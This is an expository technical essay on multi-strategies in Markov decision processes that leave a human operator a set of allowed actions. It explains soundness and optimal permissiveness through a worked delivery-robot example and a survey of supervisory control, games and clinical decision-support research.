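# Soundness and optimal permissiveness in control policies that leave choices to a human operator

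## Giving an operator a set of allowed actions instead of one instruction

A control policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation it can meet. Engineers compute such rules for robots, aircraft, factories and courses of medical treatment, and the standard kind gives exactly one action per situation. This works less well for a pilot or a doctor, who makes the final decision anyway, than for a machine that acts automatically. Several research fields therefore have methods that compute a set of allowed actions for each situation and let a human operator choose among them. Developers of these methods usually offer two guarantees about the set. Soundness concerns the harm an operator can do while staying inside the set, and optimal permissiveness concerns how much choice the operator still has.

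### The model and its terms

Suppose an operator guides a robot from a depot to a delivery point over two stretches of road. Each stretch has a slow way, which fails with probability 0.01, and a short way, which fails with probability 0.06. A failure ends the trip. The robot must arrive with probability at least 0.90.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions possible in each state, and the probabilities of the next state after each action. The robot's MDP has four states (depot, halfway point, delivery point and breakdown), and the operator has a choice in only two of them. "Markov" means that, for each action, the probabilities depend only on the current state, so the short way from the halfway point is equally risky whichever way the robot came.

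A strategy, which many authors call a policy, fixes the action for each state. Some authors let a strategy choose actions at random or depend on the past. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) allows neither, so its definitions are about the simplest in current use, and the robot example follows them. A property is the requirement, written precisely enough for a computer to check. The paper uses two common kinds. One bounds the probability of reaching a target, as in the robot's 0.90 requirement. The other bounds the expected total of some quantity, such as moves or fuel, that accumulates on the way to the target.

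A multi-strategy θ gives each state s a non-empty set θ(s) of allowed actions. A strategy σ complies with θ if the action it takes in each state, σ(s), belongs to θ(s). Goeminne and Monmege (2024), in *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*, treat a multi-strategy as representing all the strategies that comply with it. The number of compliant strategies is the product of the sizes of the allowed sets, so twenty states with two allowed actions each give 2²⁰ strategies, a little over a million.

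Under this definition, no multi-strategy on this model can express the rule "take the short way once, on whichever stretch you like", because the halfway state doesn't record which way the operator took on the first stretch. Expressing that rule requires a bigger model, with a separate halfway state for each way of getting there.

### Why leave a choice open

The main reason to give an operator a set of allowed actions is that the operator knows things the modellers left out. Many of the worked examples come from medicine. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) note that researchers often score computed treatment strategies by survival, because it is a clear goal and easy to measure. Two doses of a drug can then score almost the same even though the larger one causes severe side effects, and a patient may prefer the less invasive of two treatments that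 work about equally well. A strategy that recommends only one action hides these differences. Their method instead returns every action whose long-run score is within a chosen margin of the best achievable, and the doctor then weighs side effects, the patient's wishes and whether the equipment is available. In their test on intensive-care data for sepsis, there are 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs to choose from every four hours, so a shorter list is itself some help.

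*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) includes this gap in its mathematical model. The human observes the full state, the software receives a summary that may lose information, and the allowed set depends only on that summary. The summary might omit a doctor's conversation with a patient or a scout's impression of a player. If the missing information matters, the action that ranks first on the summary can easily be the wrong one. The robot's model also leaves out time, so an operator with a customer waiting has a reason to take the short way that no calculation on the model could reveal.

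Even when the facts are known, people can disagree about what to aim for. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, object to methods that require a single outcome to optimise when a doctor has to balance several, such as effectiveness and side effects. At each decision point, they recommend all the treatments that are not inferior on any of the competing outcomes. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, address a related difficulty with a rescue robot that should travel a short distance and also keep away from fires. A person may weight the aims differently when ranking them than when comparing them in pairs, so Chen and colleagues accept a range of weights and compute one multi-strategy to cover it.

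Limited data is another, weaker reason to offer an operator several actions. Milani Fard and Pineau (2011), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, point out that a model built from such data may be unable to identify the best of the top few actions, and suggest that the user could choose among them. This helps only if the user can recognise the best one, which they state as an assumption. They leave this case for later work and focus on the case where the model is right and several actions are nearly equal in value.

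Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, want controllers that keep working when conditions change at run time, such as when an action becomes unavailable or a new constraint makes some actions preferable to others. Someone using a single strategy then has to compute a new plan, but a multi-strategy may already allow another action, and Chen and colleagues note that taking it preserves the original guarantee. This helps only in states where the multi-strategy allows at least two actions.

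Another reason to offer a set of actions is to respect the operator's professional judgement. Milani Fard and Pineau argue that doctors are reluctant to accept computed treatment policies because the policies are so prescriptive and leave little room for the doctor's input. They offer this as motivation, and it is plausible. But a system that forbids some actions is still prescriptive, though less so than one that gives a single instruction. Straitouri and colleagues stress that their users must pick from the set, whereas users of earlier advice systems could ignore the advice. How much less doctors would object to three permitted options than to one order depends on how people respond, which can't be determined from theorems about MDPs.

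All of these are reasons to expect good choices from the operator, but the guarantees must not rely on any of them. Milani Fard and Pineau require a performance bound that holds "regardless of the choice made by the user". An alternative is to model the user, as Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2016) did in *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* for a remotely controlled drone that watches a road network. Their mission plans vary with the operator's workload, proficiency and fatigue. A multi-strategy needs no such model, but it must be safe whichever of the allowed actions the operator chooses.

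### One idea under several names

The idea predates the medical work and was first applied to systems without a human operator. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) dates supervisory control theory to 1982. The theory concerns systems such as factories and communication networks, which move from state to state through abrupt events. A "supervisor" watches these events and disables some of them, but it cannot disable others, such as a machine breaking down. The founders chose the word because a supervisor normally forces nothing to happen, unlike a conventional controller. The first reactions were cool. The paper quotes a journal reviewer who wrote that finite automata, the simple state machines on which the theory is built, "have no place in control engineering".

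*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) illustrates the approach with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each doorway serves only the cat or only the mouse. The supervisor can shut every doorway except one, but it never tells either animal where to go. The animals must never share a room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to where they started. Within those two rules, they should have as much freedom of movement as possible. In the computed solution, either animal may move first. Once the cat leaves its room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in, and the cat can roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse goes first, the cat stays shut in, and the mouse can enter only the rooms from which it can return to its own.

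*A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) develops a similar idea for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches of mode, including aircraft on conflicting courses and groups of cars on an automated highway. The method computes the largest region in which the controller can keep the system safe whatever disturbances occur. The controller may use any input in the interior of that region, but at the edge it may use only inputs that keep the system from leaving.

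Computer scientists came to the idea of allowing several actions through games in which a program plays against its environment and has to win. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies*, compared winning strategies by the behaviours they allow. Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games*, let a strategy select several moves at once and assigned a penalty for each move it blocks. Dräger and colleagues extended these penalties to games that involve chance, which include MDPs as the one-player case. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) is a comparative introduction for engineers and computer scientists, who had considered such problems "largely separately". Newer work, including *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026), uses the term "template" for a compact description of many winning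 strategies.

| Field | Name for the rule or the set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control | supervisor; "minimally restrictive" or "maximally permissive" if it forbids as little as possible | Ramadge and Wonham |
| Hybrid systems | least restrictive controller | Tomlin and colleagues |
| Games on graphs | permissive strategy, multi-strategy | Bernet and colleagues; Goeminne and Monmege |
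| Probabilistic verification | multi-strategy, permissive controller | Dräger and colleagues; Huynh and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | non-deterministic policy, set-valued policy | Milani Fard and Pineau; Tang and colleagues |
| Medical statistics | set-valued dynamic treatment regime | Laber and colleagues |
| Decision support | action set | Straitouri and colleagues |

Tang and colleagues dropped the term "non-deterministic policy" because the rule itself is deterministic. The same state always yields the same set of allowed actions, and only the user's choice from that set is left open.

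The names cover rules of the same form, but these rules don't necessarily offer the same guarantees. Straitouri and colleagues rank actions by an AI agent's scores and allow those close enough to the top, with a little deliberate randomness. A number between 0 and 1, their "level of human agency", sets how close an action must be. At 1 the human may take any action, and at 0, if the randomness is small, only the top-ranked action is allowed. They then tune this number for the best average result with real people. That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum result for the least careful user. Laber and colleagues allow treatments by comparing them with one another, rather than requiring every permitted course of treatment to meet a fixed standard. The two guarantees apply to methods that do set a fixed standard.

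### Which sets will do for the robot

Suppose the multi-strategy allows both the slow way and the short way on each of the two stretches. Four strategies comply with it. Going slow twice gets the robot there with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and each of the two strategies that go slow on only one stretch gives 0.99 × 0.94 = 0.9306. Taking the short way twice gives 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, which is below the requirement. The multi-strategy fails because its worst case fails. This is so even though an operator who tossed a fair coin at each stretch would meet the requirement, arriving with probability 0.965 × 0.965, or about 0.931.

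The multi-strategy can instead remove the short way from one stretch and allow both ways on the other. Two strategies comply with it, and the worse one arrives with probability 0.9306, which meets the requirement. The operator with the waiting customer can save time on the stretch where both ways are allowed. On the other stretch the operator has no choice, and if a fallen tree closes the slow way there, the multi-strategy allows no alternative.

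A multi-strategy is sound if the property holds whichever allowed actions the operator takes. It is optimally permissive if it is sound and no other sound multi-strategy is more permissive by a chosen measure.

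## What soundness guarantees

### The formal definition

Dräger and colleagues define soundness for a game with two players. One player is the controller, whose actions the operator picks. The other is the environment, which stands for anything that makes choices of its own and that the modellers would rather not predict. Chance enters through transition probabilities, as in an MDP. A controller strategy σ is sound for a property φ if φ holds against every environment strategy π, and a multi-strategy θ is sound for φ if every strategy that complies with θ is sound. When φ requires the system to reach a target with probability at least p, θ is sound if

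for every σ that complies with θ, and for every π: Pr(reaching the target from s₀ under σ and π) ≥ p

where s₀ is the start state.

In one worked example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may block it whenever it heads east. The property caps the expected number of moves at 5. When the second robot obstructs as much as the model allows, going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5. A multi-strategy can therefore allow both first moves, as long as it fixes the next move on each route.

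The definition covers every π as well as every σ, so the guarantee doesn't depend on predicting either the second robot or the operator. It covers only the moves that the model gives the second robot, so modelling one that could also ram the first would require a different game. The delivery robot on its two stretches of road has no opponent, so π drops out and only the operator's choices matter. If the probabilities themselves are uncertain, the definition needs a further "for every", which Huynh and colleagues add in their definition of robust soundness.

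Soundness is defined for one fixed property and one fixed start state. A multi-strategy that is sound for reaching the destination may perform very badly on fuel use, or on whatever else the operator cares about.

Removing actions from a sound multi-strategy leaves it sound, as long as every state still has at least one action, because any strategy that complies with the smaller sets also complies with the larger ones. The guarantee therefore still holds if an allowed road closes. Adding an action can only lower the worst case or leave it unchanged.

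### Checking every strategy at once

Deleting every action that a multi-strategy θ disallows leaves an ordinary MDP whose strategies are exactly the ones that comply with θ. To check θ, it is then enough to find the worst strategy in this smaller MDP and compare its result with the bound, without trying each compliant strategy separately. In a game, Dräger and colleagues have one imaginary opponent make both the operator's and the environment's choices, so the check covers the worst that the two could do together.

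Any program that finds best strategies can also find the worst strategy that a multi-strategy allows. Milani Fard and Pineau build what they call an evaluation MDP, which contains only the allowed actions and reverses the sign of every reward. They prove that the best achievable value in the evaluation MDP, with its sign reversed again, is the multi-strategy's worst-case value in the original MDP. A linear program can compute this value in time polynomial in the size of the model.

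For the delivery robot, write W(s) for the lowest probability of arriving from state s under any compliant strategy, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Then

W(s) = the minimum, over actions a in θ(s), of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′)

with W = 1 at the delivery point and W = 0 at the breakdown. Take the multi-strategy that insists on the slow way over the first stretch and allows both ways over the second. At the halfway point, W is the smaller of 0.99 and 0.94, so 0.94. At the depot it is 0.99 × 0.94 = 0.9306, the same worst case as listing the strategies gave. Each further stretch doubles the number of strategies but adds only one line to this calculation.

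The robot never returns to a place it has left, so a single pass backwards from the goal is enough to compute the values. In models with loops, the values depend on one another, and the solver has to iterate or solve the equations together. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, prove that the equations have exactly one solution when rewards are discounted, meaning that a reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much. Without discounting, there can be many solutions. If the operator may also wait at the halfway point, the equation there becomes W = min(0.99, 0.94, W), which every value from 0 to 0.94 satisfies. The correct value is the smallest, 0, because an operator who waits forever never arrives. Dräger and colleagues add constraints to their program so that it returns the smallest solution.

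### Operators who toss coins or remember the past

The definitions used for the delivery robot assume an operator who always takes the same action in the same state. Real operators may alternate between actions, act on a whim, or avoid a road for a week after a breakdown. The guarantee still covers them if the model is finite and the requirement is a single bound on a reachability probability or an expected total.

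Randomising between permitted choices can't do worse than always taking the worst of them, because it averages their probabilities of success. An operator who takes the slow way from the halfway point with probability q and the short way otherwise arrives with probability 0.99q + 0.94(1 − q), which is never below 0.94.

An operator who remembers everything and intends the worst can do no more damage than one who follows the worst fixed rule. In a Markov model, the past can change which action the operator takes next, but not what that action leads to. With one step left, the operator must take some allowed action, so their chance of arriving is at least that of the worst allowed action. With two steps left, they take an allowed action and reach a state with one step left, where the one-step bound applies. The same reasoning works for any number of steps, and as the number grows, the lowest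 chance of arriving within that many steps approaches W.

Song and Marrero prove this for discounted rewards and note that it covers a user who chooses differently on repeated visits to the same state. They also show that a single fixed strategy is the worst from every state. The corresponding facts for undiscounted problems are textbook material. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as well known the fact that reachability and safety objectives need neither memory nor randomness, and *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2019) cites the same result for total reward in finite models.

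The argument depends on the property having a single bound. Suppose a customer wants the robot to be predictable, so it must come either to the north door with probability at least 0.9 or to the south door with probability at least 0.9. Suppose the robot can reach both doors without risk and the multi-strategy allows both. Every operator who always chooses the same door satisfies the property, but an operator who tosses a fair coin on each trip sends the robot to each door with probability 0.5 and violates it.

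The difficulty comes from the "or". An analyst can check two bounds joined by "and" separately, but when they are joined by "or", a single strategy has to break both to violate the property, which a fixed rule may be unable to do. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives a small model in which any strategy that meets two such demands together must use both randomness and memory. Properties about how unpredictable a system's behaviour is raise the same problem. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* shows that a strategy that keeps track of the time can do better on them than any memoryless one.

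A more practical gap arises when operators know something the model leaves out, and these are the operators for whom the methods exist. Suppose half of all days are icy, and the short way over the second stretch fails with probability 0.12 on icy days and never on dry ones. The average is 0.06, as in the model. The slow way fails with probability 0.01 in any weather. A perverse operator who takes the short way only on icy days completes the second stretch with probability (0.88 + 0.99)/2 = 0.935, and the whole trip with probability of about 0.926, which is below the supposed worst case of 0.9306. The theorem still holds, but it covers choices based on coin flips or memory because, once the state is known, these carry no information about whether the next move will fail, whereas ice does. A sensible operator can use the same information to take the short way only on dry days, which raises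 the probability of completing the second stretch to 0.995, higher than under any strategy in the model.

### Why judging actions one at a time fails

There is an obvious shortcut for building a set of allowed actions. Compute the best achievable value V*(s) in each state, and the value Q*(s, a) of taking action a and playing optimally from then on. Then allow every action with

Q*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s)

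where ζ is the fraction of value that one is prepared to lose. Tang and colleagues explain why this filter doesn't keep the loss within ζ. Q* assumes optimal choices later on, while the operator is free to make any of the allowed ones.

With a margin of 6 per cent, the short way passes the filter in both of the delivery robot's states:

| State | Best value | Filter's threshold | Short way, then optimal play | Worst case if both ways are allowed |
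|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway point | 0.99 | 0.9306 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Depot | 0.9801 | 0.9213 | 0.9306 | 0.8836 |

An operator who takes the short way twice ends up almost 10 per cent below the best value and misses the 0.90 requirement. The shortfall grows on longer roads. Over ten such stretches, the filter still allows every short way, but an operator who always takes it arrives with probability 0.54, compared with 0.90 for one who always goes slowly.

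In a model with loops, an operator can take only actions the filter allows and still earn nothing. Tang and colleagues give an example with two places, a discount of 0.9 and a margin of 20 per cent. From the second place, going right earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, while going left leads back to the first place. If the operator goes left and then heads straight for the goal, going left is worth 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.8, so the filter allows it. But the filter allows it every time, so the operator can move back and forth between the two places forever without earning the reward.

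The filter gives a weak guarantee. Tang and colleagues prove that if every allowed action loses at most ε compared with optimal play, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). The operator loses up to ε now, up to γε at the next step, up to γ²ε at the one after, and so on, which sums to ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the figure they use for their sepsis data, the total can be a hundred times the loss allowed on a single step. Shrinking the margin ε a hundredfold would compensate, but few actions would then pass. In their test on FrozenLake, a standard puzzle in which a character crosses an icy grid, the filter exceeded the permitted loss for margins below 4 per cent, and its sets were only slightly larger than those of their own method.

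The same mistake appears in other fields. Marrero's earlier method for hypertension compared each alternative treatment with clinical guidelines at a single decision and assumed that the doctor would follow the guidelines afterwards. Song and Marrero write that such comparisons leave the cumulative effect of later choices unresolved. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, find the mistake in a common type of shield, which is software that blocks actions at run time. In their example, the last step carries an unavoidable 0.1 risk of disaster, and the agent may accept an extra 0.1 risk at each of two earlier points. Accepting one extra risk brings the total to 0.19, and accepting both brings it to 0.271. A shield that judges each extra risk as though the agent would be careful afterwards allows both, even if the total must not exceed 0.2.

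An even weaker guarantee is that the set always contains the best action. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) shows that this does not ensure good performance, using an example with one state and two actions, one of which earns 1 at every step and the other 0. The set of both actions contains the best one, but a user who always chooses the other earns nothing.

Defining the requirement in terms of the worst case solves this problem. Milani Fard and Pineau call a multi-strategy near-optimal if its worst-case value is at least (1 − ζ) · V*(s) in every state s, and Tang and colleagues adopt this definition. Whether an action is acceptable then depends on which actions the multi-strategy allows in other states, so an exact check has to consider all the allowed actions together.

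Milani Fard and Pineau also give a cautious filter that judges each action on its own. It multiplies the best later value by (1 − ζ) before comparing, in case everything after the current action goes as badly as the definition permits. Suppose the robot's arrival earns a reward of 1 and the margin is still 6 per cent. At the halfway point, the short way earns 0.94 immediately, which is above the threshold of 0.9306, so it passes. At the depot, it earns nothing immediately and its reduced later value is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.99, or about 0.875, which is below the threshold of 0.9213, so it fails. The filter therefore allows only the slow way on the first stretch and both ways on the second, which is one of the sound sets already found.

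Under the cautious rule, an action that earns no immediate reward passes only if it is optimal, however large the margin, because the factor (1 − ζ) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. This probably explains why the rule found no alternatives on the larger FrozenLake grid, where most of the reward comes at the goal.

### A guarantee given at the start

Dräger and colleagues evaluate the property only from the start state. Adding a state to the delivery robot example shows what this leaves out. With probability 0.01, the robot leaves the depot by the wrong door and ends up in a yard before the operator has chosen anything. There, the multi-strategy allows both an action that leads back to the road and one that sends the robot down a flight of stairs, which always wrecks it.

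The policy is still sound. In the worst case the robot arrives with probability 0.99 × 0.9306, or about 0.921, which is above the required 0.90. The robot could enter the yard on up to 3.3 per cent of trips before the stairs broke the guarantee. Yet an operator who finds the robot in the yard gets a list of allowed actions that includes one certain to fail, so the list does not mean that each action is safe there. The operator faces the same difficulty that Heck and colleagues describe for shields: the bound applies to the whole tree of possible runs, but a shield observes only one path through it at run time.

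Milani Fard and Pineau's near-optimality condition closes this gap because it must hold in every state. The stairs have a value of 0 and the best action in the yard has a value close to 1, so the stairs fail the condition for any margin below 100 per cent. Song and Marrero also set a loss limit for every state in which the process might start.

Guarantees for every state have to be relative to what is still possible there. No multi-strategy could guarantee a 0.90 chance of arrival from every state, because a robot that has already broken down has no chance of arriving. Tang and colleagues also argue that the margin should be a proportion rather than a fixed amount. Suppose a doctor may give up five percentage points of a patient's chance of survival. That would leave 90 per cent for a patient whose best chance is 95 per cent, but only 1 per cent for one whose best chance is 6 per cent. A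 proportional margin of 5 per cent would leave the second patient 5.7 per cent. Song and Marrero use fixed amounts that can differ from state to state, which can serve the same purpose if someone sets them carefully.

The every-state version is the one worth having for an operator who has to act in whatever state comes up, but it doesn't replace the absolute bound. For the original robot, without the yard, the best value at the depot is 0.9801, so a proportional margin guarantees the 0.90 requirement only if the margin is no more than about 8 per cent. An engineer with a legal or contractual threshold to meet has to check it separately.

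The property itself can also include a requirement on later states. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies properties with one probability requirement inside another. In one example, the system must, with probability at least 7/12, always stay in states from which it avoids an accident with probability at least 7/12. The strategy with the best overall chance of avoiding the accident, 3/4, fails this test because half of its runs pass through a state that is too dangerous. A strategy with an overall chance of 2/3 passes because it keeps to acceptable states in two thirds of its runs. The paper computes single strategies, but one could require the same of a multi-strategy. Checking it would be harder, because strategies for nested properties can need memory and randomness, and testing only operators with fixed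 habits would no longer be enough.

### Averages and single runs

With a worst-case value of 0.9306, about seven trips in a hundred still fail in the worst case. Bounds on expected cost are easier to misread. Suppose a robot must pass a sticky gate, and each attempt takes one move and succeeds with probability one half. The expected number of attempts is 2, well within a bound of 5 on the expected number of moves. But one run in 32 takes more than five attempts, and no finite limit holds for every run. If the battery lasts for exactly five moves, a multi-strategy that is sound for the expected-cost property will still strand some robots.

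*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) works out the stricter requirement for problems in which a running total must reach a threshold on every trajectory an adversary can produce, not just in expectation. At every decision, the total so far plus the worst that can still follow must reach the threshold, so the permitted actions depend on the running total as well as the current position. For the robot, this means adding the battery level to the state. A multi-strategy on the larger model can allow a risky gate when the battery is full and forbid it when the battery is low. It can also be sound for a property that must hold with probability 1, such as never running flat, if some safe route exists.

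### Sound sets and sound algorithms

"Sound" has a second, older use in this literature. An algorithm or proof method is sound if every answer it certifies is correct, and complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists. Ohlmann and colleagues prove both for their algorithm. A sound multi-strategy, by contrast, is a set of choices that meets a requirement in a model. An unsound algorithm may produce a sound multi-strategy, but it may also certify a multi-strategy that breaks the requirement.

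This problem has affected some widely used tools. The leading probabilistic model checkers, which are programs that verify properties of MDPs, use value iteration by default. It starts with the value 0 in every state, repeatedly applies an equation like the one for W, and stops when the values hardly change. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), until about a decade earlier this method gave only lower bounds on the true value, with no sound rule for when to stop. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) calls the usual stopping rule "formally unsound".

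How much this matters depends on whether the requirement is a lower or an upper bound. If the requirement is a probability of at least 0.90, a worst-case value that is too low can only make the program reject a good multi-strategy, but if the requirement is a cap on expected cost, it can make the program accept a bad one. Suppose the worst action a multi-strategy allows is to retry a step that succeeds with probability 0.001, at a cost of 1 per attempt. The expected cost is 1,000, but value iteration that stops when the figure changes by less than 0.01 gives about 990, so the program would accept the multi-strategy under a cap of 995.

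Interval iteration avoids the error by also computing an upper bound and stopping only when the two bounds are close enough. An upper bound of 995 or less would justify approval, but here every correct upper bound is above 995. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) proves the method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

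## What optimal permissiveness means

Soundness is easy to achieve on its own. A multi-strategy that allows only the slow way over both stretches is sound, but it leaves the delivery robot's operator nothing to decide. Engineers therefore look for a sound multi-strategy that allows as much as possible. This gives the operator more choice, and Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) point out in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* that a larger set of allowed actions is also easier to combine with other requirements. Someone with one sound multi-strategy for arrival and another for fuel use can keep only the actions that both allow, and the result meets both requirements as long as every state still has an action left. But "as much as possible" has several meanings, which can lead to different sets of allowed actions.

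### Measuring how much a set allows

The simplest measure counts the allowed state-action pairs:

β(θ) = Σ |θ(s)|, summed over all states s

where |θ(s)| is the number of actions that θ allows in s. Huynh and colleagues maximise this count, and Milani Fard and Pineau call it the size of the policy. In the two states where the delivery robot's operator has a choice, there are four pairs, and the larger sound sets allow three of them.

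Huynh and colleagues report their results as the share of available pairs that are allowed, counting only states that offer a choice. The robot's three pairs out of four make 75 per cent, and a single strategy would keep 50 per cent. Across their twelve benchmark models, single strategies keep between 24 and 50 per cent and the multi-strategies between 67 and 99.98 per cent. Single strategies score low because they keep exactly one action per state. The multi-strategies' scores depend on how demanding the requirement is. Almost every action in the warehouse models is compatible with it, while about a quarter to a third of the actions must be removed on an obstacle course based on FrozenLake.

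If some actions matter more than others, each pair can have a weight w(s, a) ≥ 0, and the measure becomes the total weight of the allowed pairs. Dräger and colleagues work from the other side and charge a penalty ψ(s, a) for disallowing action a in state s. The local penalty in a state is the sum over its disallowed actions, and the static penalty adds up the local penalties of all states:

pen(θ, s) = Σ ψ(s, a), summed over the actions a not in θ(s)

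static penalty = Σ pen(θ, s), summed over all states s

When ψ equals w, the static penalty is the total weight of all available pairs minus the weight of the allowed ones, so the set with the lowest penalty also has the highest weighted count. Dräger and colleagues note that the penalties serve only to compare multi-strategies, and that a value such as 7 need not mean anything by itself.

The static penalty charges as much for a restriction in a state that the system hardly ever visits as for one that the operator meets every day. Dräger and colleagues therefore also define a dynamic penalty. It adds up the local penalties along a run, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and takes the worst expected total:

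dynamic penalty = the maximum, over compliant σ and all π, of E[pen(θ, s₀) + pen(θ, s₁) + pen(θ, s₂) + …]

States where the environment moves add no penalty. In the version of the robot example with a yard, the robot enters the yard by mistake on one trip in a hundred. If each disallowed action has a penalty of 1, forbidding the stairs adds 1 to the static penalty but only 0.01 to the dynamic penalty.

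Milani Fard and Pineau mention a further measure, the sum of the logarithms of the set sizes, Σ log |θ(s)|. The product of the set sizes is the number of compliant strategies, and this sum is its logarithm, so maximising the sum maximises the number of strategies open to the operator. It also favours an even spread of choice. If a multi-strategy allows a total of six actions across two states, splitting them five and one gives five compliant strategies, while splitting them three and three gives nine, although the plain count is six in both cases. Milani Fard and Pineau use the plain count because it is easier to optimise.

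For the delivery robot, with natural logarithms and every penalty set to 1, the measures compare as follows:

| Multi-strategy | Count | Static penalty | Dynamic penalty | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways on the first stretch, slow way on the second | 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Slow way on the first stretch, both ways on the second | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Slow way on both stretches | 2 | 2 | 1.99 | 0 |

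The two larger sets score differently only under the dynamic penalty. Every trip starts at the depot, so a restriction there always adds 1 to the penalty. A restriction at the halfway point adds 0.99, because one robot in a hundred breaks down before reaching it even when the operator goes slowly. No operator would prefer the first set because of this difference.

Allowing an action can increase the dynamic penalty, as Bouyer and colleagues pointed out when they introduced penalties for games without chance. In one of their examples, a player can go straight to the goal or make a detour through a position where the only losing move has to be blocked, at a penalty of 6. Blocking the detour instead incurs a penalty of only 2. Both options win, so the best multi-strategy under this measure may forbid actions that it could safely allow.

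Bouyer and colleagues also considered long-running systems, for which they discounted later penalties or averaged penalties per step. Goeminne and Monmege extend penalties to games with several players, each with their own multi-strategy. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) considers the cost of the worst run as well as permissiveness, because a multi-strategy that blocks little may allow high-cost routes. It compares the two figures separately or gives priority to one of them. In its example, the lowest penalty of any winning multi-strategy is 2, and every multi-strategy with that penalty has a worst-case cost of at least 16.

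### Optimal, maximal and most permissive

A multi-strategy is optimally permissive if it is sound and no other sound multi-strategy does better on the chosen measure. Dräger and colleagues observe that a finite model has finitely many multi-strategies without memory or randomness, so if any of them is sound, at least one is optimal. The delivery robot's operator could have any of three non-empty sets of allowed actions in each of two states, which makes nine multi-strategies. Four of them allow the short way on both stretches and are unsound. Of the five sound ones, two allow three state-action pairs and tie for the optimum. Huynh and colleagues note that such ties can occur in general, so the optimal multi-strategy a solver returns may be one of several.

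A multi-strategy is maximal if it is sound and allowing any one more action would make it unsound. Milani Fard and Pineau call such a multi-strategy non-augmentable. Checking additions one at a time is enough, because removing actions never breaks soundness. If adding several actions together keeps the multi-strategy sound, adding just one of them does too.

A multi-strategy is most permissive if it is sound and contains every other sound multi-strategy. This is the strongest of the three notions, and it doesn't require a measure of permissiveness. A most permissive multi-strategy is the only maximal one, and it has the highest count whatever the weights.

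A maximal multi-strategy can be far from optimal. Suppose the first stretch had two short ways, each failing with probability 0.06. A multi-strategy that allows only the slow way on the first stretch and both ways on the second has three pairs. It is maximal, because adding either short way on the first stretch would let the operator take two short ways in a row. But the multi-strategy that allows all three ways on the first stretch and only the slow way on the second is also sound, and it has four pairs.

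If the measure is a count with positive weights, an optimal set is always maximal, because any action that could be added would raise the score. Awkwardly, this means that in the model with the yard every set with the highest count allows the stairs, since a set that allows them is still sound.

The literature uses "most permissive" and "maximal" loosely. Bouyer and colleagues call a strategy with the lowest penalty "most permissive" even if it doesn't contain the others. Huynh and colleagues contrast their own count with a recent shield that is maximal in a different sense, because it keeps a maximal set of policies that meet a safety threshold.

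### Why safety requirements have one largest set

Suppose the only requirement is that the system never enters a bad state, whatever happens by chance. A state is safe if some strategy can guarantee this from that state onward. Suppose also that the multi-strategy must guarantee this from every safe state.

Such a multi-strategy must forbid, in each safe state, every action that might lead to an unsafe one, because no strategy can guarantee avoiding a bad state from there. Forbidding these actions is also enough, since the system then stays forever among the safe states, none of which is bad.

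Soundness thus reduces to a test that each action passes or fails by itself:

a may belong to θ(s) exactly when every state that a can lead to from s is safe

Take two multi-strategies that pass this test and form their union, which allows an action in a state if either of them does. Every action in the union has passed, so the union is sound. The same holds for the union of all sound multi-strategies, which contains each of them and is therefore most permissive. It always leaves the operator an action in a safe state, because the strategy that makes the state safe must begin with an action that passes. (Unsafe states play no part in the comparison, since there is nothing left to guarantee there.)

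The proof fails if the guarantee only has to hold from the start. Suppose a robot could enter a cellar with an open shaft. One multi-strategy forbids entering the cellar but allows driving into the shaft, which does no harm because the robot never gets there. Another allows entering the cellar but forbids driving into the shaft. Each is sound from the start, but their union lets the operator drive the robot into the cellar and down the shaft. Supervisory control theorists avoid the same problem by assuming that each supervisor disables everything it can once the system has left the behaviour that this supervisor allows.

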